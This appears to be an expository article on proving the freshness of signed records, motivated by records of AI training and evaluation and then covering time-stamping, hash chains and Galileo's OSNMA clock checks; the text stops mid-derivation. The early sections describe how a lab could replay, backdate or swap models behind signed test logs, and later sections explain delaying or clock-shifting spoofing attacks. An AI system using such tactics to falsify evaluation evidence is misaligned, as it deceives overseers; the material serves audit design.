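# Clock checks as evidence of freshness in signed records of AI training and evaluation

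## What does it mean for a signed record to be fresh?

A message or record is fresh if it is current and not an old one presented again. Computer security treats freshness separately from authenticity (who produced the record) and integrity (whether anyone has altered it since). Digital signatures work well for authenticity and integrity, but they do not by themselves show that a record is fresh. This matters to anyone who relies on signed records of how a developer trained an AI model or how the model did in a test, because much of the value of such a record depends on when it was made. The obvious remedy is to compare the time stated in the record with a clock, but this check is only as reliable as the clock.

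Suppose that in September a laboratory gives a regulator a signed report stating that a model passed a safety test on 3 March. If the signature is valid, the regulator knows that somebody with the laboratory's private key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. But Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, observes that a signature on a log of an AI agent's actions shows which key the software held, not what the software was, so an operator could swap the model and still produce validly signed logs. Even if the laboratory is competent and really ran the test, three doubts about time remain.

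A signed report may be genuine but old. For example, a laboratory might resend a file it first sent in April, even though the model behind the same product name has since changed. Presenting a genuine old record as new is called replay, and a replayed record passes every signature check because it is genuine. Satellite navigation has the same problem. Fernandez-Hernandez, Walter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Independent Time Synchronization for Resilient GNSS Receivers* that a receiver needs a clock accurate to within hours even if the satellites sign their data, because otherwise an attacker could feed it expired orbit data with valid signatures.

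The date may also be false. The laboratory's own software wrote "3 March", and the signature covers whatever the software wrote. If the rules required a test before the model's release in mid-March and the laboratory ran it in May, the laboratory has a motive to backdate the record, that is, to give it a time earlier than when it was created. *Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS)* (Housley, 2009), an internet standard for signed and encrypted messages, defines the signing-time field as the time at which the signer "(purportedly)" signed. It does not require that time to be correct, and it leaves the recipient to decide whether to believe it. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009), written for the US standards agency NIST, concludes that a signed date gives no assurance about the time of signing unless the recipient has reason to trust the accuracy of the time.

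The laboratory may also have repeated the test in July, and the model may have failed. The March report would then be genuine and correctly dated but misleading. A recipient can't rule this out from the March report alone, because the newer result would be in another document. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a general model of attestation, which means signing a statement about the state of a machine, a model or a computation so that someone else can check it. It defines a claim as fresh if it still reflects the latest state of the thing it describes. It also notes that the state may change immediately after the signing. A recipient can only limit the time since signing to an interval it is willing to accept.

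### Hashes, signatures, tags and nonces

Systems address these doubts almost entirely with a handful of cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two documents with the same hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) point out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that nobody can fabricate a document to fit an existing hash, so a hash must have been computed after its document was written.

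A laboratory can commit to a report by publishing its hash (the commitment) before it shows the report itself. If it publishes the hash in March and the report in September, anyone can recompute the hash and see that the report existed in March in exactly this form. Until September, the hash reveals almost nothing about a long report, though a hash of a single word such as "pass" hides very little, because a reader can hash both possible answers and compare. The usual fix is to add a long random number to the text before hashing.

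A log becomes a hash chain when each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Updating that stored hash changes the next entry's own hash, causing a mismatch in the entry after it. Cryptographers also build chains out of hashes alone. They hash a secret random number, hash the result and so on, and then reveal the values in reverse order. Anyone who has the most recently revealed value can check the next one by hashing it once, but cannot predict it.

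The signer computes a digital signature with a private key and everyone else checks it with the matching public key, so being able to check a signature doesn't make someone able to sign. A tag, also called a message authentication code or MAC, is a short code computed from a message and a single secret key that sender and receiver share. Tags are small and quick to compute, but anyone who can check one can also make one. Housley warns that if the key leaks, someone can modify the content without detection. A tag is therefore evidence only if it arrived while the key was still secret. Some systems make use of this. In TESLA, the protocol that the European satellite navigation system Galileo uses, the sender deliberately publishes the key a little later than the tag.

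The last tool is the nonce, an unpredictable number that the party checking a record sends to the signer, who must include it in the signed answer. Barker uses the word more broadly, for any value with a negligible chance of repeating, including timestamps and serial numbers, but recommends a random one. Unpredictability matters because a signer who could guess the number could prepare the answer beforehand.

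Sokolov tried this on a small scale with records of an AI agent's actions. An emulated security chip signed measurements of its host machine, together with a value computed from the recorded outcome and a fresh nonce. The check failed when Sokolov replayed an earlier signed answer against a new nonce, and when he attached a forged outcome to a genuine answer. Because the chip was software and the record was synthetic, the experiment is evidence that the logic works, but not that any real machine is secure.

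### After, before and in order

A claim about when a record was made may be that it was made after a certain moment, before a certain moment, or in a certain order relative to other records. These claims need different kinds of evidence. Bayer and colleagues explain the difference through causality. A document must be later than any unpredictable event it reports, and earlier than any event it causes that other people observe. A record tied to both kinds of event can be dated to the interval between them, regardless of the date its author wrote on it.

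To check that a report was made after 1 September, the regulator can send a nonce on that date and require the laboratory to sign it along with the report. If no regulator is available to send one, the laboratory can include a signed statement of the time from a time-stamping authority, a third party that issues such statements. Barker finds that both arrangements show only that the signature is later than the nonce or the timestamp. The signed message may be of any age, so the laboratory could sign its March result in September, together with the September nonce, and pass the check.

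Whether the re-signed March report counts as fresh depends on the definition. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft IETF standard, ties freshness to the nonce, which should let the recipient tell that the signer generated the evidence for the current exchange. The report may well meet this definition, but it fails the wider test of reflecting the latest state if the model has changed since March. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may store values when it starts up and sign them only once it has a network connection and a nonce. They make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still good, which is reasonable when the signer is a well-designed chip but gives little assurance when the signer is the party under suspicion.

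Evidence that a report existed before a given time has to come from outside the laboratory, because the laboratory could have written anything in the report after that time. In Barker's scheme, the laboratory sends the hash of its report to the time-stamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time. A recipient who trusts the authority then knows that the report existed by that time and has not changed since. The laboratory might still have signed the report months after writing it. To date the signature, the laboratory or the recipient has to send the signature itself to the authority.

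The two kinds of evidence combine into an interval. Let the authority issue one timestamp at time *a*, which the laboratory includes in what it signs, and another at time *b* on the resulting signature. If *t* is the true time of signing, then *a* < *t* < *b*. With *a* at 9:00 and *b* at 9:05, the laboratory signed within those five minutes, and the interval is only as wide as the laboratory's delay in asking for the second stamp. (Barker's document is no longer guidance in force. NIST (2025) proposed in April to withdraw it, on the ground that other standards bodies had since produced fuller guidance on time-stamping, and NIST did so on 1 July. The reasoning about what each scheme shows is unaffected.)

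All of this depends on the authority's honesty. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta proposed a time-stamping service that linked its customers' hashes in a chain, and claimed that nobody needed to trust the service. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, a paper by Just from the late 1990s, showed that a user and the service could still backdate a document by working together. Having many witnesses with no stake in the matter makes such collusion hard. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a hash in a newspaper every day, so that copies would end up on microfilm in many libraries. One printed hash can cover many documents if the service combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. The owner of one document among a million would need to keep about twenty hashes to show that the document was included.

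A hash chain is the natural evidence for the order of entries, and Bayer and colleagues give the laboratory notebook as a case where the exact sequence matters as much as the dates. But a chain doesn't show when its entries were made, so a laboratory could compute a year of consistent, correctly linked entries in one afternoon. Entries can be dated when outsiders see parts of the chain. If the latest hash appeared in a newspaper on 1 April, every entry up to that point is older than 1 April. For this reason, Bayer and colleagues imagine a company linking its own accounts and sending the closing hash of each period to an outside service.

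The doubts about the laboratory's report therefore need different remedies. Evidence of "after" exposes a replayed signature. Evidence of "before" exposes a backdated report, or at least leaves its claimed date unsupported. The failed test in July is harder to address. A chain with outside witnesses stops the laboratory from quietly removing the July entry later, but it does not force the laboratory to make the entry.

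### Offset, drift and control of the clock

Each of these arrangements eventually depends on someone's clock. A clock's offset is its reading minus the true time, and its drift is the rate at which the offset changes. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a clock accurate to five parts per million, which may gain or lose up to five seconds in a million seconds. Its error can grow by 0.432 seconds a day, about 13 seconds in thirty days and a little over two and a half minutes in a year. If the clock starts 20 seconds slow and loses time at the full rate, its offset after thirty days is about minus 33 seconds.

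*It's Galileo time*, by Ardizzon, Laurenti and colleagues, lists temperature, ageing of the quartz crystal and imperfect calibration as the main causes of clock drift in vehicle receivers, and derives limits on the total error from manufacturers' datasheets. These limits don't cover deliberate changes to the clock. Someone with access to it can set it six months wrong in one step, and it will still run at an accurate rate afterwards.

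So it matters who controls each party's clock. The attester, here the laboratory, produces the signed statement, and the verifier, here the regulator, decides whether to believe it. Either may use a time source, which can be a chip on the circuit board, a server on the network, a satellite signal or a time-stamping authority. The laboratory controls the clocks on its own computers, and this may still be true when it uses special hardware. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor isolated from the machine's owner, but Birkholz and colleagues report that in many of them the only available clock is outside the isolated part, so the time it gives the isolated part cannot be trusted. The regulator owns its clock, but if the clock is set from an unprotected network, anyone who can tamper with the network can change the time it shows. A time-stamping authority runs its own clock,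 and the other parties trust the time it reports.

A nonce avoids much of this, because the verifier only needs to remember when it sent the number and the attester needs no clock. But the verifier has to send the nonce before the record is signed. A regulator who opens a filed report two years later never sent one, and so has to rely on someone else's clock.

Satellite navigation offers an unusually well-documented comparison. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) give the rule for a receiver's clock, and both Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues and Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024), in *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers*, have analysed such rules mathematically. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) reports tests on real equipment showing that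 a receiver can pass the check while both its own clock and the signal are far behind the true time.

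## How does delayed key disclosure authenticate a satellite message?

Galileo's navigation satellites broadcast to all receivers at once, and a receiver has no way to send them a nonce or ask for a message it missed. Any proof that a message is genuine therefore has to arrive in the broadcast itself, which has very little room. Galileo provides this proof through OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), a free service that adapts TESLA and its late disclosure of keys.

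### Why Galileo does not sign every message

Each Galileo satellite sends one page of data every two seconds, and 15 pages make up a 30-second sub-frame. Galileo was already in use when its designers added authentication, so they put the new data into reserved fields in the message format. The European Union's *Galileo OSNMA SIS ICD* (2022), the official specification of the signal, allots 40 bits per page to authentication, or 600 bits per sub-frame. The shorter of the two digital signatures that Galileo supports has 512 bits, so a satellite would need 13 pages, or 26 seconds, to send one.

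berthub.eu's *Galileo's Proposed Authentication Algorithm*, written before the launch, points out that such a signature is longer than the message it would protect. One signature for a whole sub-frame would just fit, but receivers often lose pages, and a receiver that missed even one could not check the signature. If satellites signed every message, a modern receiver listening to many of them on several frequencies might also have to verify 20 signatures a second, which would strain a small processor and its battery. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* that cryptography with a shared secret key is a thousand to a hundred thousand times more efficient than signing. Processors are much faster now, but the messages still have too few bits to spare for signatures.

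Tags are much easier to fit in because the sender can truncate them. Galileo's tags are 40 bits long. A forger who doesn't know the key can only guess the tag, with about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of being right, and can't check the guess while the key is secret.

If Galileo gave every receiver the same secret key, the owner of any receiver could extract it and impersonate the satellites to all the others, because anyone who can check a tag with that key can also make one. A broadcast therefore needs some asymmetry between the sender and the receivers. Signatures create it mathematically, while TESLA creates it by delaying the release of the key. For a short period only the sender knows the key, so any valid tag that exists before the sender discloses it must have come from the sender.

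### The key chain

If a satellite broadcast a new random key every 30 seconds, the receiver couldn't tell whether a key came from Galileo or from an attacker who had invented both the key and the tag. Signing each key would solve this, but the signatures would again take up too much space in the message.

TESLA instead takes its keys from a chain of repeated hashes. The operator starts from a secret random key *K_N* and hashes its way down to the root key *K_0*. In simplified form:

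*K_i* = Hash(*K_i+1*)

The operator signs and publishes *K_0*, then uses the other keys in the reverse of the order in which it generated them, starting with *K_1*, *K_2* and *K_3*. Anyone who has received *K_5* can compute *K_4* but not *K_6*.

One signature, on *K_0*, is enough to authenticate every key in the chain. Once a receiver has verified that signature, it can check *K_5* by hashing it five times and comparing the result with *K_0*. If they match, *K_5* belongs to Galileo's chain, and the receiver can store it and check *K_6* with a single hash. If the receiver misses *K_6* and *K_7* but picks up *K_8*, it can compute both missing keys from *K_8*.

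In Galileo's actual formula, the operator hashes each key together with two more inputs, the time of a sub-frame and a random pattern specific to the chain, and then shortens the result to the length of a key, currently 128 bits. Each key therefore belongs to one sub-frame. The chain advances by 2,880 keys a day, so checking a key against a month-old root key would take about 86,000 hashes. To spare receivers this work, Galileo broadcasts a newly signed root key from further along the same chain at least once a day.

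Signatures are slow to send on this channel. The signed message that carries the root key fills eight blocks when the key is 128 bits and the signature is 512 bits. Each satellite sends one block per sub-frame, so a receiver that picks up only one satellite needs four minutes to collect the message. A receiver with a clear view of the sky may finish sooner, because different satellites can send different blocks at the same time.

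To check the signature, the receiver needs Galileo's public key, which may stay in force for several years. Satellites broadcast this key every six hours, and the receiver checks it against a single hash that it already holds. The hash combines 16 items in pairs, much as a time-stamping service combines its customers' documents. All trust in the system starts from this hash, which the receiver gets from the factory or an official server rather than from the satellites.

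### Data, tag and key in three sub-frames

*Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes how authenticating one set of data spans three successive sub-frames. Suppose these are sub-frames 100, 101 and 102 of the current chain, the first begins at 12:00:00 on Galileo's clock, and the satellites broadcast key *K_102* in sub-frame 102.

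| Galileo's time | What the satellite sends | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:30 | Navigation data | Stores the data |
| 12:00:30 to 12:01:00 | A tag computed from the data and *K_102* | Stores the tag, which it cannot check yet |
| 12:01:00 to 12:01:30 | The key *K_102* | Hashes *K_102* and compares the result with *K_101*, then recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one |

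If both comparisons succeed, the receiver accepts the data from 12:00:00 as authentic. If the key doesn't match the chain, or the tags differ, it discards what failed. The satellites broadcast data, tags and keys continuously. Sub-frame 101 also contains new navigation data and the key *K_101*, which the receiver uses to check the tags from sub-frame 100, so a receiver that has been running for a while can authenticate some data every 30 seconds.

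The satellite computes the tag from the navigation data, the time of the sub-frame, its own number, the number of the satellite whose data the tag protects, the tag's position in the message and the status of the service. While the key is secret, anyone who attaches a genuine tag to another satellite's data or to another time will cause a mismatch.

The shortest delay between a tag and its key, *T_L*, is 30 seconds because of where each is placed in the sub-frame. In each sub-frame a satellite has 480 bits for tags and a key. It sends six 40-bit tags, each with 16 bits of accompanying information, and then the 128-bit key, which leaves 16 bits unused. The tags take up roughly the first 20 seconds and the key most of the rest. The last tag in sub-frame 101 therefore ends about 30 seconds before *K_102* begins in sub-frame 102, and the first tag precedes that key by nearly 50 seconds.

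This arrangement delays the receiver's first authenticated position. A simple receiver that already holds a verified root key needs at least 90 seconds to get one, and up to 119 seconds if it misses the start of a sub-frame. Galan and colleagues shortened the wait by combining pages from different satellites and by using the fact that orbit data often stay the same for several sub-frames. On signals they recorded under an open sky, their software took 68.8 seconds on average and 44 seconds at best. They put the usual time to a first position without authentication at 30 to 60 seconds.

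### After disclosure, anyone can make a valid tag

From about 12:01:30 in the example, everyone who has been listening knows *K_102*. Anyone can then write false orbit data for sub-frame 100 and compute the same tag Galileo would have made for them. A receiver that got these data and this tag for the first time would find that the key fits the chain and the tag fits the data. Hashing *K_102* also gives *K_101*, *K_100* and every earlier key, so each new key makes everything the chain has authenticated so far easy to forge.

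A tag is evidence only if it arrived before its key was made public. Hashing cannot test this, because an early tag and a late one consist of the same bits. The receiver has to use its own clock to judge whether the key could already have been public when the tag arrived.

Perrig and colleagues put this test before all the cryptographic ones. In their version of TESLA, a receiver notes when a message arrived, works out the latest time the sender's clock could have shown at that moment, and checks that the sender would still have been keeping the key secret. If not, the receiver treats the message as unauthenticated, even though it may only have been slow. They call verifying these timing conditions "by far the most delicate point" in the security of an implementation. They stress that the protocol is secure whether the delay before the key is disclosed is short or long, but a short delay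 causes receivers to reject more genuine messages that arrive late.

Tags and signatures differ most once a record is old. A signature remains hard to forge years later because the signer never discloses the private key, whereas a TESLA tag is evidence only to those who received it before its key was disclosed. Perrig and colleagues state that a receiver can know a message is authentic without being able to prove it to a third party. If a lorry's recording device stores a day's navigation data, tags and keys, and an inspector reads them a month later, the tags alone don't show that the data is authentic, because anyone could have computed them by the end of that first day, when the keys were public. The inspector has to trust the device's record of when the tags arrived.

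An auditor would be in much the same position if a laboratory protected its test log with tags and later published the keys. The tags would help only if someone outside the laboratory had received them before the keys were published and had kept a trustworthy record of when the tags arrived.

### One chain for all satellites, and slow tags

In ordinary TESLA each sender has its own key chain, but Galileo's satellites share one and all broadcast the same key in each sub-frame. A receiver among tall buildings can therefore assemble the key from fragments sent by several satellites if it can't get the whole key from one. Sharing also means that once any satellite has disclosed a key, anyone who receives it can forge the tags that all the satellites made with it.

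The shared chain also helps because not all satellites can send authentication data at the same time. In December 2022 the European Union said that 20 did. The selection changes over time, and receivers can't know it in advance. The remaining satellites fill the field with zeros, but their data still get tags because the satellites that do send authentication data also send tags for others, which is called cross-authentication. In the layout Galan and colleagues describe, three of the six tags in each sub-frame protect the orbit and clock data of other satellites.

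Some tags, called "slow" tags, protect the same orbit and clock data as ordinary ones, but their key comes ten sub-frames, or 300 seconds, later. A slow tag from sub-frame 101 in the example would use *K_112*, which the satellites begin to broadcast in the sub-frame that starts at 12:06:00. The extra time helps receivers whose clocks are too uncertain for ordinary tags. Perrig and colleagues suggested running several chains with different delays in parallel, but Galileo gets the same effect from a single chain by making slow tags with a key that is broadcast later.

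Slow tags make the receiver wait longer. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), a receiver that already has the root key should, in 95% of cases, obtain a first authenticated position within 130 seconds with ordinary tags and within 460 seconds with slow ones.

### What OSNMA authenticates

OSNMA authenticates navigation data, the numbers a satellite transmits about itself and the system. These include its orbit, its clock error, a correction for signal delay in the upper atmosphere, and flags that show whether the satellite is healthy. Separate tags protect the figures for converting Galileo's time to Coordinated Universal Time and to GPS time.

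A receiver computes its own position. It measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive, converts this time into a distance (the range), and combines the ranges with the satellites' positions. OSNMA does not authenticate the range. Because light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, shifting a signal's arrival by one microsecond changes the range by about 300 metres without altering the data. A receiver can therefore hold authentic data and still compute a false position, for example if someone relays the genuine signal with a delay. The European Union warns that OSNMA "does not guarantee by itself the authenticity of a navigation solution", which is the position and time that the receiver computes.

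The tag covers the time given in the signal, so a receiver that got the tag before its key can be confident that Galileo sent that time. But if someone records a message at 12:00 and replays it at 15:00, the message still gives the time as 12:00, and its tag and key still match. The cryptography links the data to the stated time, and a receiver can check that this time is current only by comparing it with another clock.

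### The service since 2025

Work on the design began in 2013, and public testing started on 15 November 2021. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, the official page for users, gives 24 July 2025 as the date the initial service became operational.

A receiver needs four satellites to compute a position. The operator has a modest target of providing ordinary tags for at least four visible satellites in at least 95% of all 30-second intervals over a year, anywhere in the world. The European Union does not guarantee the service, and it restricts the use of OSNMA to purposes that do not affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. It also has no plans at this stage to certify receivers, so buyers depend on manufacturers to have implemented the checks correctly. This is a weakness because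 those checks include the check of time, which is the one test that the satellites can't perform for the receiver.

Adoption has nevertheless gone beyond trials, according to *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), a notice from EUSPA, the EU agency that operates the service. Since December 2025, the EU has required every newly registered truck and bus to have a smart tachograph, a device that records driving, with OSNMA. The Japanese company Furuno Electric has presented a timing receiver for critical infrastructure, Romania requires authenticated Galileo positions on its new patrol vessels, and the chip maker Qualinx has built the protocol into hardware for wearables and asset trackers. The agency has an interest in presenting the first year as a success, and it gives no figures for how many receivers are in use or how many false signals they have caught. It acknowledges that OSNMA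 neither prevents spoofing (the broadcast of false signals) nor protects against jamming. It plans to extend the tags to more of Galileo's data and to GPS navigation data, and to add a separate service that authenticates the ranging signal.

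## What must the receiver's clock guarantee?

A Galileo receiver may use OSNMA only if it can set a limit, *B*, on how far its clock may be wrong in either direction. If the clock reads 12:10:00 and *B* is 10 seconds, the true time should lie between 12:09:50 and 12:10:10. The European Union's receiver guidelines require *B* to be below half of *T_L*, the minimum delay between a tag and its key. *T_L* is 30 seconds, so a receiver may use all tags if *B* is below 15 seconds. If *B* is larger but below 165 seconds, the receiver may use only slow tags, whose keys come 300 seconds later. Otherwise, OSNMA "shall not be used".

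The guidelines state this rule in two ways that are easy to confuse. The main text requires synchronisation to within *T_L*, or *T_L* + 300 seconds for slow tags, and only an annex gives half of each figure as the limit on *B*. The two agree if the larger figure is the width of the whole interval in which the true time may lie, from *B* below the clock's reading to *B* above it. A manufacturer who took 30 seconds to be the permitted clock error would allow twice the actual limit. The guidelines date from January 2024, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA in force Reference Documents* still includes them.

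*Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025) lists time synchronisation among the things a receiver must implement properly. In a Stanford doctoral thesis, *Designing Cryptography Systems for GNSS Data and Ranging Authentication*, Anderson (2024) complains that people in the field often treat synchronisation as an afterthought or ignore it.

### From the key's delay to a limit on the clock

A forger has to wait for the key, and by then the time stated in the signal is at least *T_L* old. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues therefore start from the condition that rules out forged data:

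*t_true* − *t_sig* < *T_L*

The receiver can't test this directly because it doesn't know the true time. It has only its own clock's reading, *t_loc*, and the limit *B*. To be safe it must assume the worst case, in which its clock is slow by the whole of *B* and the true time is *t_loc* + *B*. Putting this into the first condition gives one that the receiver can test:

*t_loc* − *t_sig* < *T_L* − *B*

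Suppose *B* is 10 seconds, so the signal must be less than 20 seconds behind the receiver's clock. Someone holds the signal back for 30 seconds, just long enough to forge its data. At 12:10:00 true time, the signal gives the time as 12:09:30, and the receiver's clock, which is as slow as *B* allows, reads 12:09:50. The difference is 20 seconds, so the receiver refuses the signal. The difference would be 30 seconds with an accurate clock and 40 with a clock 10 seconds fast. With the slow clock, a receiver that ignored *B* and compared the difference with *T_L*, which is 30 seconds, would have accepted the forgery.

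The same argument works for any values. The difference between *t_loc* and *t_sig* equals the clock's offset minus the signal's offset. A signal that is late by *T_L* passes only if the clock is slow by more than *B*, which the receiver assumes is impossible. No forgery can pass while that assumption is true, but the test can't verify it because the receiver measures only the difference between the two offsets.

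Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues set out four preconditions, of which this assumption is the first.

| Precondition | What it requires | With *T_L* = 30 and *B* = 10 | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding | The clock's error is smaller than *B* | The clock is less than 10 seconds wrong | Forged data may pass |
| Synchronisation | *t_loc* − *t_sig* < *T_L* − *B* | The signal is less than 20 seconds behind the clock | The data may be forged, and the receiver stops |
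| False alert | *B* < *T_L*/2 | 10 is less than 15 | The receiver may refuse genuine signals |
| Signal replay | *t_loc* and *t_sig* differ by less than *B* | The signal is within 10 seconds of the clock | The signal may be a replay, or the clock may be wrong |

The replay check is stricter than the synchronisation check whenever *B* is below 15 seconds. In the example, a signal 15 seconds behind the clock passes the synchronisation check, because the key must still have been secret when the data arrived. It fails the replay check, because a genuine signal could not appear that late on a clock with an error below 10 seconds. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues let the designer decide whether the receiver should then stop, or raise an alert and continue.

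The replay check can also reveal a slow clock, as long as the signal reaching the receiver is genuine. A signal more than 10 seconds ahead of the clock can't be a late forgery if the clock is within its limit, but it may mean that somebody calibrated the clock badly.

### Slow clocks and fast clocks

A receiver whose clock is too slow treats a key as secret after the satellites have disclosed it, which helps a forger. A fast clock doesn't help a forger, but it makes the receiver treat the key as public too early and refuse genuine data. The original TESLA protocol therefore limits only how far the receiver's clock may fall behind the sender's.

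Suppose the receiver still assumes that *B* is 10 seconds, but its clock is 25 seconds fast. A genuine signal then looks 25 seconds old, and the receiver rejects it. If the clock is 25 seconds slow, a forged signal that arrives 30 seconds late looks only 5 seconds old and passes both the synchronisation check and the replay check. The user of the fast clock learns that something is wrong, but Anderson and colleagues point out that with a slow clock the protection fails without warning.

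The 15-second limit on *B* mainly prevents false alarms. If *B* were 20 seconds, the receiver would have to refuse any signal 10 or more seconds behind its clock. A clock running 15 seconds fast would be within its limit but would make the receiver refuse genuine signals. If *B* were above 30 seconds, the receiver would refuse them even with a perfectly accurate clock. Forgeries would still fail in each case, because the receiver subtracts *B* before it compares.

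A designer could divide the tolerance differently. For example, a receiver could allow its clock to be up to 30 seconds slow, but it would then have to refuse any signal that looked late. According to Anderson and colleagues, this would give a 50% chance of false alarms if the clock started out exact and was equally likely to drift either way. They prefer an even split unless the designer knows the clock tends to drift in one direction.

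### The proof of receipt safety

Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues designed their checks for when a receiver starts up. Anderson and colleagues add a check on every message and prove that it works. In their terms, a message has receipt safety if both it and its tag reached the receiver before the satellites released the key.

Let *θ* be the clock's offset (negative when the clock is slow), and let *t_k* be the time the satellites are due to release the key. The proof has four steps.

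1. The receiver has established that its clock is slow by less than *B*, so *θ* > −*B*.
2. It notes when the message and the tag arrived by its own clock, and accepts them only if the later of the two readings is before *t_k* − *B*.
3. A reading equals the true arrival time plus *θ*, so the true arrival time is before *t_k* − *B* − *θ*.
4. Because *θ* > −*B*, the sum *B* + *θ* is positive, and the true arrival time is before *t_k*.

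In the earlier example of sub-frames 100 to 102, the satellites begin to send the key *K_102* at about 12:01:20. With *B* at 10 seconds, the receiver accepts only tags that arrived before 12:01:10 by its own clock. If the clock is 10 seconds slow, it reads 12:01:10 just as the satellites begin to send the key. The last genuine tag ends at about 12:00:50, so even on a clock 10 seconds fast, it arrives about 10 seconds before the cutoff.

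The proof assumes an adversary who can overhear, intercept, create and delay messages, knows Galileo's time perfectly and computes forgeries instantly, but cannot break the hash functions or tags. Anderson and colleagues also state that the adversary "cannot tamper with" the receiver's independent clock. The proof's first step depends on this assumption. If someone sets the clock back by more than *B*, the receiver can still carry out the second step as before, but the conclusion no longer follows.

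How reasonable the assumption is depends on who has the receiver. An airline wants accurate positions for its aircraft, so it has good reason to protect their clocks. But a truck's tachograph records working hours, and both the driver and the employer who owns the truck can reach the device and may gain from a false record.

Anderson and colleagues also treat *B* as an absolute limit, although they admit that no physical clock has one. For instance, radiation can flip a bit in the register that holds the time. If a clock stays within *B* only with high probability, the guarantee weakens by the probability that the clock exceeds *B*. Anderson and colleagues simulated clocks with offsets of up to twice *T_L* in either direction and signals with various delays, and found no case in which a receiver accepted a forgery while its clock was within the limits. These simulations are a useful check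 on the algebra, but they don't test whether real clocks stay within their limits.

Boureanu and Wesemeyer's *Formally Verifying the Newest Versions of the GNSS-centric TESLA Protocol* also relies on synchronised clocks. It models Galileo's protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches every possible run of a protocol for attacks. In about 70 minutes on a laptop, Tamarin proved that an attacker can't forge or alter a message that the receiver accepts, provided that the sender's private key is secret and the sender and receiver have synchronised clocks. The receiver accepts replayed messages that arrive within the permitted interval and rejects later ones. The model has two satellites and chains of only five keys, and it represents time as a series of steps rather than in seconds. The analysis supports the protocol's logic but assumes, rather than tests, that the clocks are synchronised.

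### Why the satellite signal cannot set the clock

The receiver needs a source for its limit *B*. Satellite receivers normally correct their clocks using signals from the satellites, whose atomic clocks are far more accurate than the clock in a truck or phone. For OSNMA this would be circular, because the receiver uses its clock to detect late signals, and a late signal that had set the clock would appear to be on time.

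*Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) proves that a receiver relying on any one-way signal cannot tell a delay in the signal from an error in its own clock. A receiver in a known place adds the expected travel time to the time the signal left and compares the result with the arrival time on its own clock. If the clock is exactly right but someone has delayed the signal by 40 seconds, the receiver gets the same numbers as it would from a prompt signal and a clock 40 seconds fast. It therefore sets a correct clock back by 40 seconds.

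Signatures and tags can't reveal the delay. Narula and Humphreys also consider receivers that monitor the signal's strength or direction, or that compare their results with those of other receivers. These measures make the attack harder, but a well-placed adversary can get around each of them, so none gives a guarantee.

Experts disagree about how strictly to apply this result. Anderson and colleagues say that a receiver must never adjust its independent clock from a broadcast signal. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a receiver which has passed all its checks could recalibrate from the signal, if it has some confidence that the signal is genuine. They recognise that an adversary could then gradually pull the clock back by delaying the signal a little more each day. In their example, with a clock accurate to five parts per million and a *T_L* of 6 seconds, this would take more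 than a week. They consider it highly unlikely to succeed against an airliner, which moves around and rarely goes a day without power. The argument is weaker for a receiver that stays in one place. The European Union takes a middle position. It warns that a time computed from authenticated data "is not itself authenticated", so a receiver that uses this time to reset its clock has to take account of the risk.

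The disagreement is sharper over slow tags. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues propose that a receiver which has been off for weeks could authenticate data with a slow tag and then use the signal to correct its clock, again assuming that the signal is trustworthy. Anderson and colleagues prove that authenticating data with a slow tag does not make it safe to use ordinary tags. Suppose *B* is 100 seconds and a signal arrives 60 seconds late. The slow tag's key is still secret, so the data is genuine and the receiver is right to accept it. But the time in the signal is a minute old, and a clock set from it would be too far behind for ordinary tags. A receiver whose clock is good enough only for slow tags must keep waiting for their keys until it gets the time from an independent source.

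### Setting the clock through a two-way exchange

An independent source can be another trusted clock or a server that the receiver can query. The receiver can measure how long the server takes to answer, which limits how much delay anyone could have added. Narula and Humphreys prove that two-way communication is necessary for setting a clock securely, but not sufficient. Both sides must also send signals that an adversary can't predict, and there must be no faster route between them that an adversary could use to make a signal arrive early. They must know how long the round trip should take, including any processing time, and be able to measure how long it actually takes.

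These conditions are hard to meet in the power grids and financial networks that Narula and Humphreys consider, where clocks must agree to within a fraction of a millisecond. OSNMA requires clocks to agree only to within seconds. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues expect a round trip over an ordinary internet connection to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and an adversary who delays the messages can cause an error of at most half that time.

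Anderson and colleagues work out exactly what the receiver learns from such an exchange. The receiver sends a nonce and notes the time on its own clock, *τ_1*. The server notes the arrival time, *t_2*, and sends back a signed reply containing the nonce, *t_2* and the time of the reply, *t_3*. The receiver notes when the reply arrives, *τ_4*. Neither message can arrive before the other side sends it, which is enough to put limits on the offset of the receiver's clock:

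−(*t_2* − *τ_1*) < *θ* < *τ_4* − *t_3*

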